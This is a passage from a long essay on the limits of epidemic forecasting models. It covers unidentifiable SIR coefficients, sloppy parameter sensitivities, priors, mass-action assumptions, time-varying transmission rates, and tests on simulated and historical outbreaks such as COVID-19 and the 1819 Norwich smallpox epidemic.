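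Good forecasting and good policy advice can therefore come from different models. *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* argues that when no available model matches the process generating economic data, statistical devices without causal content may forecast best, yet need not have implications for policy. It proposes starting from the statistical forecast and correcting it with the economic model's estimate of what the policy will change. For an epidemic, a forecaster would estimate the growth rate from recent cases and subtract c × β, with β based on outside evidence about the infectious period. Errors in the assumed mechanism would then affect only the correction, because the baseline comes from the case counts.

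A forecaster who lacks that outside evidence can still report a range. *Structural models for policy-making* (2021) objects to the usual practice of treating estimated coefficients as if they were the true ones. It proposes working with a set of plausible values and treating the choice of policy as a decision under uncertainty. If the infectious period in the example could be anything from 5 to 10 days, a 55 percent cut in contacts leaves a growth rate between −0.02 and 0.035. Only a cut of two thirds or more would stop growth across the whole range. A government could choose that cut without knowing the true infectious period, though the measure might be stricter than needed.

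### Sloppy models

The best-known defence of predicting with unidentified coefficients comes from cell biology. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division and daily rhythms, each with between about ten and more than 200 coefficients. They calculated how much each model's behaviour changed when they altered its coefficients in various combinations. A few "stiff" combinations had large effects, while many "sloppy" ones had almost none. In all but one of the models, the sloppiest combination had to change more than 1,000 times as much as the stiffest to have the same effect on behaviour.

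Early in an SIR epidemic, the predicted number of infections is sensitive to the difference β − γ (a stiff direction) but barely changes when β and γ rise or fall by the same amount (a sloppy direction). In epidemic A, raising β from 0.40 to 0.44 while leaving γ unchanged more than triples the number infected after 30 days.

Sloppiness explains how a model can predict well with poorly known coefficients. Brown and colleagues, whose work Gutenkunst and colleagues build on, used only 68 data points to fit the 48 coefficients of a model of cells' responses to growth factors. The 95 percent interval for every coefficient still spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model's predictions were tight, including those for the effects of a drug that blocked part of the signalling network, and experiments confirmed some of them.

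Gutenkunst and colleagues also tested measuring each coefficient directly. For one prediction that involved 24 coefficients, an experimenter would have had to measure all 24 to within 25 percent to match the precision of the fitted model. For about 18 of the 24, the prediction became useless if that coefficient was known only from an informed guess, to within a factor of 1,000, even when the other 23 were measured to within 25 percent. Fairly good separate measurements can therefore predict worse than a fit that leaves every coefficient uncertain, because the fit constrains the stiff combinations and the separate measurements may not. Likewise, a forecast of next week's epidemic should use the growth rate fitted to recent cases rather than a β and a γ from two different studies, because small errors in each can add up to a large error in their difference.

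The argument carries over less well to new measures. The cell data came from 14 experiments, while an epidemic usually supplies one curve from one place. The drug also changed the system simply, switching off one branch of the network and leaving the model's other coefficients as they were, so the prediction met the condition in Marschak's maxim. A cut in contacts changes which combinations of coefficients matter. After the 55 percent cut, the growth rate is 0.45 × β − γ, so raising or lowering β and γ by the same amount, which had no effect before, now changes the forecast. Fitting the early curve more closely would not help, because that curve was insensitive to the combination the new forecast depends on.

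A narrow range of predictions does not show that the model is right. *Predictive power of non-identifiable models* simulates a chain of four signalling steps and fits a simplified two-step model to the last step's output. When the pattern of stimulation changed, the simplified model's predictions were wrong. Its 80 percent band was still about as narrow as the correct model's, even though three of the simplified model's five coefficients were very uncertain. Such errors can arise because details that a modeller could safely leave out under one set of conditions may become important under another, as White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) explain in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*.

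Gutenkunst and colleagues accept part of this, granting that a model may fit the data and still be wrong in significant ways, for instance because it represents two pathways as one. They also put little value on predictions made from the best-fitting coefficients alone, and ask for uncertainty bounds that cover every set of coefficients consistent with the data. Such bounds account for unidentified coefficients but not for a missing mechanism, such as a barrier that has kept the virus from most of a city.

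### Predictions from all the values that fit

Simpson and Maclaren (2024), in *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models*, show how to calculate such bounds. One of their examples closely resembles β and γ. A population with density C grows at a rate λ up to a maximum density K, while harvesting removes a share d of it each day:

dC/dt = λ × C × (1 − C/K) − d × C

Observations of C, however precise, determine only the net growth rate λ − d and the density at which the population levels off, K × (λ − d)/λ. In a simulation with λ = 0.01, d = 0.002 and K = 100, net growth is 0.008 a day and the population levels off at 80. The model was fitted to 11 noisy observations from this simulation by trying 125 million combinations of the three coefficients. Every combination that fitted acceptably was then run forward, and the envelope of the resulting curves is the prediction.

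The data constrained λ reasonably well, but the 95 percent intervals for d (0 to 0.010) and K (74 to 200) extended to the upper limits that Simpson and Maclaren had set for their search. The envelope still followed the population curve well because every retained combination had nearly the same net growth and the same final density.

They did the same with measurements of coral regrowth on a reef, using a more flexible growth curve. The growth coefficient could lie between 0.0021 and 0.020 a day, almost a tenfold range, but the final coral cover lay between 78 and 86 percent. A reef manager who needed only the final cover could use this estimate.

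Simpson and Maclaren argue that working through the coefficients, instead of extrapolating the curve directly, makes it easier to extend predictions to new scenarios. In their harvesting example, a new scenario would be a ban on harvesting, which sets d to 0. With the coefficients used to simulate the data, the population then rises from 80 to 100. But the observations fit equally well if there was never any harvesting and K is 80, in which case the ban does nothing. They also fit if d was 0.010, λ was 0.018 and K is 180, in which case the population more than doubles.

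Simpson and Maclaren's method would correctly show this as a very wide interval, but the top of the interval depends on the upper limit chosen for d. If they had searched values of d up to 0.02 and widened the other limits to match, the top of the forecast interval after a ban would have risen to 280 with the same data. They acknowledge that the limits a user sets partly determine the result when the data can't identify a coefficient. Some limits have a physical basis, such as the rule that a density can't be negative, but others rest on the analyst's judgement.

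### Averaging over the coefficients that data leave open

Bayesian forecasters use probabilities instead of hard limits. They start with a prior for each coefficient, which gives the probability of each possible value before they see the data. They then raise the probabilities of values that fit the data well and lower those of values that fit badly. The forecast is an average over all the values, weighted by the updated probabilities. This has advantages over picking one set of coefficients, because the forecast includes uncertainty about the coefficients the data leave open, and other researchers can see and criticise the priors.

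For combinations that the data don't distinguish, though, the updated probabilities are the same as the prior ones. Suppose a forecaster gives epidemics A and B equal odds. Both fit the early case counts equally well, so the odds stay equal. Averaging the two outcomes of the 55 percent cut in contacts gives a rise to about 1,700 infected people after thirty days for every 1,000 at the start. If another forecaster believes that short infectious periods are more likely and gives A odds of nine to one, the average is a fall to about 780. Both forecasters have used the same data correctly. If the odds of nine to one come from good studies of infected people, the second forecast is better because of those studies.

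*Dynamic causal modelling of COVID-19* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to COVID-19 by adapting a method that Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and others had used to model groups of nerve cells. Its extended SEIR model tracks people's location, infection status, symptoms and test results, and has 21 coefficients, each with a prior. The team fitted it to daily cases and deaths up to 4 April 2020 in countries whose outbreaks were already well advanced, and used each country's estimates to inform the others. They also compared versions with different between-country effects switched off and averaged them according to model evidence, a score that rises with accuracy and falls with complexity.

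They defended the large number of coefficients by arguing that the shape of a curve contains much more information than its total, and that comparing models removes redundant coefficients. To account for changing behaviour, their model has people leave home less often as infections rise, so the forecast includes the response to the epidemic and the modeller doesn't have to guess future policy. This version had much stronger model evidence than versions in which people reacted to visible symptoms or to positive tests. But the comparison covers only the first weeks of the pandemic, so it can't show that people would respond the same way to a later wave.

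The data moved some estimates far from their priors. The prior for contacts outside the home was 48 a day, and the UK estimate was 16. The estimate of the infectious period, which separates epidemic A from epidemic B, hardly moved from its prior of 3 days. The UK estimate was 2.9 days, with a range of about 2.2 to 4.0. Any forecast that depended on the infectious period therefore relied on a value the group had assumed at the start.

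The size of the population at risk affected the results even more. The group treated each country as if it had one large city at risk, with a prior of 1 million people, and estimated 2.5 million for the UK. On that basis they forecast with 90 percent confidence that 13,000 to 22,000 people would have died in the UK within five weeks, and that over 90 percent of Londoners at risk would be immune by 12 June. The official UK count passed 30,000 deaths in the first week of May, but by then it included deaths outside hospitals, which it had left out in early April.

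Two months later, *Effective immunity and second waves* (2020) revised the model and set a much looser prior for the effective population, centred on 8 million. The UK estimate rose to 33 million, 13 times the April figure, and immunity in this population now peaked at 11 percent. The number of immune people changed much less, from roughly 2.2 million to 3.6 million. The two models differ in other ways too, but the contrast between them closely resembles that between the confined and widespread accounts of the city's first wave.

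The June paper also forecast second waves. The group fitted 32 versions of the model, each assuming a different duration of immunity from 1 to 32 months, and pooled the evidence from ten countries. They estimated that immunity lasts about three months, with a 90 percent interval less than one month wide. For the UK, this implied a second peak of 60 deaths a day on 9 January 2021. Deaths did peak that January, but at more than 1,000 a day.

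The date was close, but the model could not represent what drove much of that wave, including a more transmissible variant that did not exist in June. Friston and colleagues described the three months as "effective" immunity, which might reflect people mixing more or the virus mutating as well as a loss of antibodies. That makes the estimate harder to refute but also harder to use. If immunity fades, the timing of the next wave follows from the timing of the first, but if people mix more, it depends on decisions they have not yet made.

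The group acknowledged in April that their method tends to produce overconfident intervals, and in June that their conclusions held only for the models they had considered. *Dynamic causal modelling of immune heterogeneity* (2020), a later paper on the same model, lists the April report with one peer review, which had not approved it. In a check on Italy, the group withheld ten days of data that included the peak in deaths, and the data for most of those days fell within the forecast's 90 percent intervals. When they cut off the data much earlier, the model failed to predict the peak, which they attributed to the lack of constraints in the early data.

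Forecasters can check how much a forecast depends on a prior by changing the prior within reasonable bounds and refitting the model. A forecast of next week's cases should barely change, because it depends mostly on recent counts. If a forecast of a lockdown's effect or of the next wave changes a lot, more case counts of the same kind won't resolve the uncertainty, and the money is better spent on a blood survey or a study of how long people stay infectious.

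## The physical basis of the transmission equations

A modeller who multiplies β by 0.45 to represent a 55 percent cut in contacts assumes that β depends on contacts. When S and I are numbers of people in a population of N, β appears in the term βSI/N, the number of new infections per day. That term is based on an assumption about how people meet.

### Random mixing and mass action

The term βSI/N is based on the assumption that people meet at random, so if half of a town's people are susceptible, half of the people an infected person meets can catch the disease.

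Chemists use a similar rule, the law of mass action, which the Norwegians Cato Guldberg and Peter Waage stated in 1864. It relates a reaction to the product of the amounts of the reacting substances. In a well-stirred vessel, doubling either concentration doubles how often the two kinds of molecule collide. *The Law of Mass-Action in Epidemiology* (Heesterbeek, 2005) credits Anderson McKendrick, later the co-author of the 1927 paper, with bringing the law into epidemiology. McKendrick had learned mathematics from a textbook for chemists, and in 1912 he described infection among guinea pigs as the result of a "collision" between an infected and an uninfected animal. The malaria researcher Ronald Ross reached the same formula at about the same time without using chemistry.

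In 1929 the statistician Herbert Soper tried to reproduce Glasgow's measles epidemics with a mass-action model and could not get good forecasts. He suspected "a false analogy", since people have few contacts compared with molecules and partly choose those contacts. Heesterbeek agrees that no real population mixes this way, but defends the law of mass action as a null model, a simple baseline for measuring the effect of more realistic mixing.

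Animal experiments have also contradicted the law of mass action. *How should pathogen transmission be modelled?* (McCallum, Barlow and Hone, 2001) describes one in which researchers exposed gypsy moth caterpillars to a virus on oak trees. Under mass action, the estimated β should have been the same at every density, but it fell as the density of either infected or susceptible caterpillars increased.

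McCallum and colleagues also distinguish βSI/N from βSI. Under βSI, each person in a city twice as dense has twice as many contacts, while under βSI/N each person has the same number of contacts at any density. Case counts from one city of constant size cannot show which is right, because dividing by a constant only rescales β. The choice matters when a modeller uses a β from one place in another.

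### The parts of β

β is the number of contacts a person has per day multiplied by the chance of infection per contact, and contact surveys measure the number of contacts. In a pre-pandemic survey, UK adults reported an average of 10.8 contacts a day. If infected people have that many and β is 0.21, about one contact in 50 leads to infection.

Jarvis, Van Zandvoort and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19*, put similar questions to 1,356 UK adults between 24 and 27 March 2020, just after the national lockdown began. Respondents reported 2.8 contacts a day on average, a fall of 74 percent. Assuming that the chance of infection per contact and the infectious period had not changed, Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the reproduction number had fallen from 2.6 to 0.62, or to 0.37 if only skin-to-skin contacts spread the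 virus. They had this result before case counts could show any effect. But the survey supplied only the proportional fall in contacts, and the starting value of 2.6 came from earlier research.

The assumption that the chance of infection per contact stays constant can fail. *CoMix*, a paper on the Belgian version of the survey, found that reported contacts implied a reproduction number above 1 from the third survey round until mid-July 2020. Yet reported cases kept falling until about the start of July. The chance of infection per contact had probably dropped, perhaps because people met outdoors or kept their distance.

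Household studies come closest to measuring the chance that an infected person passes on the disease during a contact. Researchers follow the people who live with a known case and count how many catch the disease. If 20 out of 100 do, the chance is 20 percent, but that covers the whole illness and many hours of contact. A modeller still has to convert it into the chance for a single short contact, such as a conversation in a shop.

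Quilty, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the drivers of heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, tried to derive the chance of infection from laboratory evidence. They combined the reported length of each contact with published data on how much virus people carry on each day of an infection and how often laboratories can grow live virus from their samples. Their model still needed one scaling coefficient that no measurement supplied. They chose the value that made R0 2.5, the figure in earlier research, so part of the transmission rate still came from the epidemic itself.

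The timing of infection is easier to measure. Contact tracers sometimes find pairs of people in which one infected the other, and the gap between their first symptoms helps determine γ. While cases are growing, recent infections are over-represented among these pairs, so the average gap is too short unless it is corrected.

### What the term leaves out

Random mixing assumes that everyone has the same contact rate, but before the pandemic UK adults under 30 reported 12.1 contacts a day and those aged 70 or over reported 7.6. Groups with more contacts tend to catch a disease earlier, so early growth depends more on their behaviour than on the average person's. Once enough of them are immune, growth slows even though many people in other groups remain susceptible. An SIR model with random mixing and the same early growth therefore tends to predict too large an epidemic. Modellers can replace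 β with a table of transmission rates between age groups, but eight groups need 64 rates, so they usually take the relative rates from contact surveys and fit only the overall scale.

People also differ in how easily they catch a disease. The most susceptible tend to catch it first, so transmission falls faster than the number of susceptible people. *Heterogeneous Susceptibles-Infectives model* (2008) derives a transmission term in which such differences raise S to a power. If susceptibility follows an exponential distribution, for example, S becomes S². With R0 at 3, infections then peak when 42 percent of the population has caught the disease, and the epidemic ends after infecting 67 percent. If everyone were equally susceptible, these figures would be 67 and 94 percent.

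Regular contacts have a similar effect. Someone with ten regular contacts who catches a disease from one of them has only nine left to infect, and the same source may already have infected some of those. *SIR epidemics in dynamic contact networks* (2007) models people who exchange contacts at an adjustable rate. Very fast exchange gives the ordinary SIR model, and no exchange gives a fixed network. *Exploring the limits of the law of mass action* (2024) instead keeps the mass-action term and adjusts β to how well connected the network is.

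Superspreading makes small outbreaks hard to predict. Quilty and colleagues cite research in which 20 percent of COVID-19 infections caused around 80 percent of transmission, and they found that differences in contacts explained more of this than differences in the amount of virus people shed. Suppose R0 is 2.5, one infected person in five infects 12.5 others on average, and the rest infect nobody. About 82 percent of single imported cases then start no lasting outbreak, compared with about 11 percent if everyone were equally likely to infect others. In a large epidemic these differences average out, unless the people who infect many others are also more likely to catch the disease. Growth then slows early, as it does with age groups.

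People's response to risk can end a wave long before susceptible people run short. With β at 0.21 and γ at 0.07, a 63 percent cut in contacts stops growth when only a tenth of the population has been infected. Infections rise again if people resume their usual contacts. A modeller who holds β constant at 0.21 would attribute the same peak to a shortage of susceptible people and infer that two thirds of the population has been infected, rather than a tenth.

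Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, simulated 100 epidemics in which people reacted to recent deaths. An SEIR model without this reaction fitted the early data well but had large errors after the first peak. Even with the correct model, they could not estimate the reaction accurately from first-wave deaths alone, because people react with a delay that can last as long as the wave. Small samples of data on behaviour improved the early estimates considerably. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan assumed these data were exact, but real mobility records contain errors.

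### Reconstructing β from an infection curve

A modeller can allow for all these influences at once by letting β change from day to day. Let I' be the daily change in the number infected. The SIR equation is

I' = β × S × I / N − γ × I

and rearranging it gives

β(t) = N × (I' + γ × I) / (S × I)

The quantity I' + γ × I is the number of new infections per day, that is, the rise in the number infected plus the number who recovered or died. Subtracting all infections so far from the initial number of susceptible people gives S:

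S(t) = S(0) − [I(t) − I(0)] − γ × ∫ I(u) du

The integral adds up the number infected from the start to day t. Once the modeller has chosen γ, N and S(0), everything else on the right-hand side comes from the infection curve. Running the SIR equations with this β(t) returns the same curve exactly.

The formula is easier to read with g for the daily growth rate of the number infected and s for the susceptible share:

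β(t) = (g + γ) / s

If γ is 0.07 and infections are growing by 5 percent a day, β is 0.13 when 90 percent of people are susceptible and 0.27 when only 45 percent are. The infection curve is the same in both cases.

The formula works just as well on curves that have nothing to do with disease. Suppose the number of hotel guests in a resort grows by 5 percent a day in June and shrinks by 3 percent a day in September, in a country so large that s stays close to 1. The formula gives a β of 0.12 in June and 0.04 in September. With these values, the SIR equations reproduce the guest numbers perfectly, although no transmission took place.

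Pollicott, Wang and Weiss (2009), in *Recovering the time-dependent transmission rate from infection data*, proved that an SIR model with a time-varying β can match almost any infection curve, and they warned of "a serious danger of over-fitting". The curve must be smooth and always above zero, and the number infected must never fall as fast as the removal rate γ, which is how fast it would fall with no new infections. With γ at 0.07 per day, a fall of 10 percent a day would require a negative number of new infections.

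The starting value of β must also be small enough that the susceptible people don't run out before the curve ends, because a larger β(0) implies fewer of them at the start. Infinitely many starting values meet this condition, and each gives a different β(t) that fits the curve perfectly. Requiring S(0) to be no larger than the population narrows the range but doesn't reduce it to a single value. Pollicott and colleagues obtained similar results for models with a latent period or fading immunity.

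The reconstructed β can still be informative. Pollicott and colleagues applied their method to UK measles notifications from 1948 to 1956 with four very different starting values. In every case, β had two strong cycles, one repeating once a year and the other three times a year, and was lowest in the summer holidays. The calculation did not use the school calendar, so the match is good evidence that contacts at school drove transmission. The long-run trend was less reliable, since some starting values made the peaks of β grow from year to year.

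Jagan, deJonge and colleagues (2020), in *Fast estimation of time-varying infectious disease transmission rates*, removed the dependence on the assumed number of susceptible people by repeating the calculation between epidemic peaks. This suits diseases that return regularly, but a new virus in its first wave has no earlier peak to use.

Heesterbeek recounts a nineteenth-century dispute over why epidemics end. William Farr held that the germ weakens as it passes from person to person, and John Snow held that the epidemic runs out of susceptible people. In the formula, a weaker germ lowers β and a shortage of susceptible people lowers s. The growth rate depends only on γ and the product β × s, so the dispute could not be settled from a curve alone, because either explanation, or a mixture of them, can account for the same decline.

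### Curves without epidemic equations

Some forecasters skip the compartments and fit a curve directly to cumulative cases, C. In a Gompertz curve, the growth rate of C shrinks by the same proportion every day. If C is growing by 10 percent a day and that rate shrinks by 5 percent of itself daily, C ends at about 7.4 times its present value. The error function makes C follow the area under a bell curve, so daily cases fall exactly as fast as they rose. A Richards curve can be lopsided:

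dC/dt = r × C × (1 − (C/K)^θ)

Here r is the early growth rate, K is the final total and θ controls how suddenly growth slows.

When θ = 1, the Richards curve is the same as McKendrick's 1912 equation for a disease without recovery. K in McKendrick's equation is the number of animals in the group, so it can be checked without the case data by counting the animals, and a mismatch would show that the equation is wrong. When the curve is used only to describe the data, K is whatever number makes the curve fit, so this check isn't available.

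Many applications of epidemic models are close to curve fitting. Kermack and McKendrick drew their Bombay curve from the formula 890 × sech²(0.2t − 3.4), where t is the week and sech² is a symmetrical bell shape. They had derived it as an approximation to the SIR model, but it has three fitted numbers and the model has four unknowns: the infection rate, the removal rate and the starting numbers of susceptible and infected people. *SI epidemic model applied to COVID-19 data in mainland China* fits a Richards-type curve to the case data and then calculates the transmission rate β from that curve by formula. *A novel indicator in epidemic monitoring through a case study of Ebola* also fits its curves before constructing β(t), so in both papers β restates the fitted curves.

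A purely descriptive curve makes fewer assumptions than the transmission equations. But it has no terms for contacts or immunity, so a forecaster cannot use it to represent a lockdown or a vaccine, or test it against a blood survey.

### The comparison with friction

Defenders of fitted coefficients compare β with the coefficient of friction. An engineer can calculate a braking distance from a measured coefficient without a theory of how rubber grips asphalt. Similarly, a forecaster can use a β estimated from recent cases without knowing how much contacts, habits and weather each contribute to it. Defenders add that depletion is a real constraint, because each infection leaves one fewer susceptible person, so a wave cannot grow forever, whatever happens to β. *Modelling epidemics* (2021) calls models of this family excellent strategic tools, but warns that adding compartments gives an illusion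 of realism and introduces two new coefficients each time.

Critics reply that the engineer's friction coefficient is useful because it carries over from one road to the next. If the engineer had to measure friction again after every skid, the measurements would describe past skids but could not predict new ones. A modeller who re-estimates β whenever a forecast fails has much the same problem, because any rise in cases can be attributed to a higher β and any fall to a lower one, so no outcome is evidence against the equations. Critics of SUTRA object to its repeated re-estimation for this reason. Depletion of susceptible people limits how freely the modeller can adjust β only if the number of susceptible people is known, and it usually isn't when the reporting fraction is unknown.

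The comparison with friction holds when β stays constant or changes with something that researchers measure separately. Measles in post-war Britain met this condition because β followed the school year, so a forecaster in June could expect it to fall in August. Contact surveys can provide a similar separate measurement in a pandemic, but only of changes that have already happened, and the Belgian results show that they miss changes in the chance of infection per contact.

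### Testing a model on quantities it was not fitted to

A model fitted to reported cases also implies other quantities, such as the share of people who have been infected, the infectious period and the fall in contacts during a lockdown. Comparing these with separate measurements tests the mechanism, because a model with the wrong mechanism could easily get them wrong. The clearest example is a blood survey, which estimates the share infected. But modellers often use a survey to set the reporting fraction, so the model matches that survey automatically and the match is no evidence for the model. A later survey would be a test if the modellers published their prediction first and kept the reporting fraction fixed. The survey must also be precise enough, because an estimate of 20 to 30 percent cannot separate a model that implies 23 percent from one that implies 27.

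Smallpox killed 530 people in Norwich, England, in 1819. The surgeon John Cross recorded the deaths month by month, the city's population, and details of 112 affected families. Olson and Reluga (2024), in *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic*, fitted several models to the cumulative deaths. They estimated from Cross's notes that 13,333 people were susceptible and that one case in six was fatal.

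| Model | Susceptible at the start | Share of cases fatal | Infectious period | People infected | Typical error in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | not in the model | 1 in 6 | not in the model | 3,157 | 5.5 |
| SIR, Cross's figures | 13,333 | 1 in 6 | 3 days | 3,172 | 5.2 |
| SIR, number susceptible fitted | 3,827 | 1 in 6 | 21 days | 3,198 | 2.7 |
| SIR, fatal share fitted | 13,333 | 1 in 21 | 21 days | 11,142 | 2.7 |
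| Contacts vary between people | 13,333 | 1 in 6 | 15 days | about 3,200 | 2.6 |

The SIR model with Cross's figures fits only slightly better than the bell curve, and its infectious period of 3 days is far too short for smallpox. Fitting either the number susceptible or the fatal share halves the error. Those two versions fit equally well, because deaths determine only the product of the two numbers, but one implies more than three times as many infections as the other. The last model keeps Cross's figures but lets contact rates differ between people. Its infectious period and its R0 of 5.7 are closer to modern estimates. Olson and Reluga conclude that the assumption of random mixing, not Cross's record-keeping, was probably at fault.

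Cross's account partly contradicts this. He wrote that three quarters of the susceptible people caught the disease. The SIR model with 3,827 susceptible people gives 84 percent, while the model with varied contacts gives only about 24 percent of 13,333. Olson and Reluga regard 13,333 as an upper limit on the number susceptible, since Cross's sample included only families with a case. But the SIR model with 3,827 implies an R0 of about 23 if nobody in the city were immune, several times the usual estimates for smallpox. The deaths alone barely distinguish the two models, whose typical errors differ by about a seventh of a death.

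## Tests on simulated epidemics and past waves

To see how badly a forecast can go wrong, researchers can simulate an epidemic, so that they know the true outcome. They choose the coefficients, run the equations, add noise to the daily counts, fit a model to part of the curve and compare the result with the simulated epidemic. The fitted model usually has the same equations as the simulation. No real epidemic follows a model's equations exactly, so a forecast of a real epidemic should do worse with the same noise. Fitting a model to the early part of a past wave is a harsher test, because the equations, the coefficients and the assumption that conditions won't change all have to hold. When such a forecast fails, the failure alone doesn't show which of them was wrong.

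### The size and length of an epidemic

Melikechi and colleagues, whose fits to a simulated epidemic gave R0 values from 1.88 to 5.01, also calculated how far the true coefficients could lie from a modeller's estimates before a standard statistical test had an even chance of detecting the difference. They assumed that the modeller had 60 days of counts from the same simulated city of 10 million, covering half the time to the peak, and that the health authority found every infection. The modeller's estimates were β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, which give an R0 of 3. If both are too high or both too low, each can be wrong by about 0.045. The true R0 could then be 2.2 or 6.7, and the test would miss the difference half the time.

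If the true R0 is 6.7, the forecast of infections up to ten days after the peak is too low by more than 5 percent of the population, and the forecast length of the epidemic is too short by more than 20 percent. If the true R0 is 2.2, the forecast of infections is too high by nearly 10 percent of the population, and the epidemic ends about 10 percent sooner than forecast. These errors are modest compared with the error in R0, because an uncontrolled epidemic infects most people whether R0 is 3 or 6.7. The size of a milder epidemic is harder to forecast. With β at 0.21 and γ at 0.14, R0 is 1.5, and the same calculation gives a range of about 1.4 to 1.7. The share of people who catch the disease could then be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent, according to the formula for the final size of an epidemic.

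Melikechi and colleagues describe the noise in this test as 20 percent of new cases, but in their formula it is 20 percent of the number of people currently infected. With β at 0.21, that is about as large as the day's new cases. If the noise were a fifth of new cases, the same calculation would put R0 between about 2.8 and 3.3. The errors in a simulation are therefore a lower bound on the errors with real data only if the simulated noise is no worse than the real noise. Real noise is worse in one respect, because a change in testing can distort the counts in the same direction for weeks, while simulated errors differ from day to day and partly cancel out.

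Melikechi and colleagues then fitted the SIR model to New York City's reported cases from 29 February to 14 March 2020. Since the counts could not determine the reporting fraction, they repeated the fit with several assumed values. The last column below gives the result of the final-size formula for each fitted R0.

| Assumed reporting fraction | β | γ | Infectious period | Growth rate, β − γ | R0 | Share infected by the end |
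|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 19.69 | 19.03 | 1.3 hours | 0.66 | 1.03 | 6 percent |
| 5 percent | 4.82 | 4.22 | 5.7 hours | 0.60 | 1.14 | 23 percent |
| 10 percent | 2.20 | 1.58 | 15 hours | 0.62 | 1.39 | 50 percent |
| 20 percent | 1.07 | 0.46 | 2.2 days | 0.61 | 2.35 | 87 percent |
| 25 percent | 0.86 | 0.24 | 4.2 days | 0.62 | 3.58 | 97 percent |

The growth rate hardly changes from row to row, while the forecast final size ranges from a small outbreak to nearly the whole city. Nobody stays infectious for only an hour or two, so a modeller who took the infectious period from clinical studies would have avoided the worst of these fits. But a growth rate of 0.62 a day means that cases double every 27 hours. Much of that growth probably came from the expansion of testing in those two weeks, and knowing the infectious period does not correct for it.

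### What a modeller can learn before the peak

Some features of an epidemic are much easier to learn from early counts than others. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) simulated an SIR epidemic in which 60 percent of people were susceptible and 1 percent infected at the start. With β at 1.25 and γ at 0.2, R0 was 6.25 and the epidemic peaked after about nine days. Each day's count had a mean of 1,000 times the infected share, or about 240 at the peak, and varied around that mean only by chance. The modeller knew the testing rate and the initial number of infected people, but had only wide ranges for β, γ and the initial susceptible share.

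Case and colleagues calculated how much more probable the data made the true value of each quantity. By the day of the peak, the true values of the initial growth rate, the height of the peak and its date had become, on average, more than 20 times as probable. The increase was much smaller for R0 and the final size of the epidemic, hardly larger than for the separate coefficients, and it was smallest for β.

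Their explanation is that the earliest counts determine little more than the growth rate. As growth slows, the modeller can rule out combinations of coefficients that put the peak at the wrong height or date, but many values of β still fit. The modeller can estimate the removal rate γ only after the peak, when new infections are few and the number infected falls at a rate of nearly γ a day. Knowing γ then rules out more of the remaining combinations. Raising the number of observations from 10 to 40 made little difference if all of them came before the peak.

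Case and colleagues then varied β and the initial susceptible share, and found that smaller outbreaks were generally harder to learn about, even though they provided more days of data before the peak. For a quarter of the combinations, the true susceptible share was on average slightly less probable given the data up to the peak than it had been before any data. A government that shrinks an epidemic therefore also makes it harder for modellers to estimate how much each measure achieved.

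The simulations provide favourable conditions, with a known testing rate and almost no noise. Their coefficients also never change, so infections peak only because fewer people remain susceptible, whereas most first waves of COVID-19 peaked for other reasons.

### Turning points

*Predictability* (2020), a paper by Mario Castro and colleagues, adds confinement to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter and leave confinement at different rates, and infections start to fall only if the balance between those rates keeps enough people at home. With β at 0.4, γ at 0.2 and few people immune yet, the number infected shrinks by 0.8 percent a day if confinement leaves 48 percent of people free to mix, so 1,000 infected people become about 620 after sixty days. If it leaves 52 percent free, the number grows by 0.8 percent a day, and 1,000 become about 1,620. A forecaster in the first week of a lockdown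 would have to know the share within a few points to say whether a peak was coming.

Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spain's first wave. The data confined the coefficients to a fairly narrow range, but the curves produced by coefficients in that range soon diverged. While cases were still rising, forecasters could not tell from a slowdown when the peak would come or whether the lockdown was strict enough to produce one. The same thing happened with error-free simulated data, so more careful counting would not have solved the problem. They concluded that the model was reliable in the short term but not the medium term, and that forecasters should give probabilities for different outcomes instead of a single curve.

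They reach a harsher verdict than Case and colleagues, mainly because the two groups model different things. Slowing growth signals a coming peak when the cause is a shortage of susceptible people, but a peak caused by a lockdown depends on how many people keep to the lockdown next month.

Published forecasts for Wuhan varied widely in early 2020. Weston Roda and colleagues fitted SIR and SEIR models to the city's confirmed cases and attributed the variation mainly to coefficients that the case counts could not identify. The SIR model did much better than the SEIR model on a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra coefficients. Zhang, Ponce and colleagues (2021), in *An integrated framework for building trustworthy data-driven epidemiological models*, conclude from Roda's work that complex mechanistic models are more prone to this problem than simple ones. That is a reason to be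 wary of extra compartments when the only data are case counts, but it doesn't show that the simple model has the right mechanism.

The economist Ivan Korolev reached a similar result in 2021 with a model of both cases and deaths. Many sets of coefficients matched the early data equally well but gave very different long-run forecasts. He could estimate R0 only after taking several features of the disease, such as how long people stay infectious, from other research.

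Zhang and colleagues fitted an extended SEIR model to New York City's daily cases, hospital admissions and deaths from the end of February 2020 to early February 2021, and found that these data together gave unique estimates of the fitted coefficients. Their β changes at each of seven stages, such as the stay-at-home order, the mask mandate and the return of indoor dining. Data can determine a stage's β only once the stage has begun, so they had to assume values for the months ahead. Their results on vaccination and indoor dining are therefore scenario projections, and identifying the earlier coefficients doesn't test those projections.

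*Inefficiency of SIR models in forecasting COVID-19 epidemic* (Moein, Nickaeen and colleagues, 2021) compared the forecasts of a fitted SIR model with the infections that followed in the Iranian province of Isfahan. The model forecast infections reasonably well over short intervals but failed to predict the longer course of the epidemic.

### Infections outside the official count

A model can match every published number and still give the wrong number of infections. Luca Gallo and colleagues tested this in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, using a simulated epidemic in which some infected people never have symptoms. The health authority counts people with symptoms and people who have recovered, but cannot detect anyone who is infected without symptoms. The modeller had to estimate six coefficients and three starting values from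 50 days of these counts, with about 3 percent noise.

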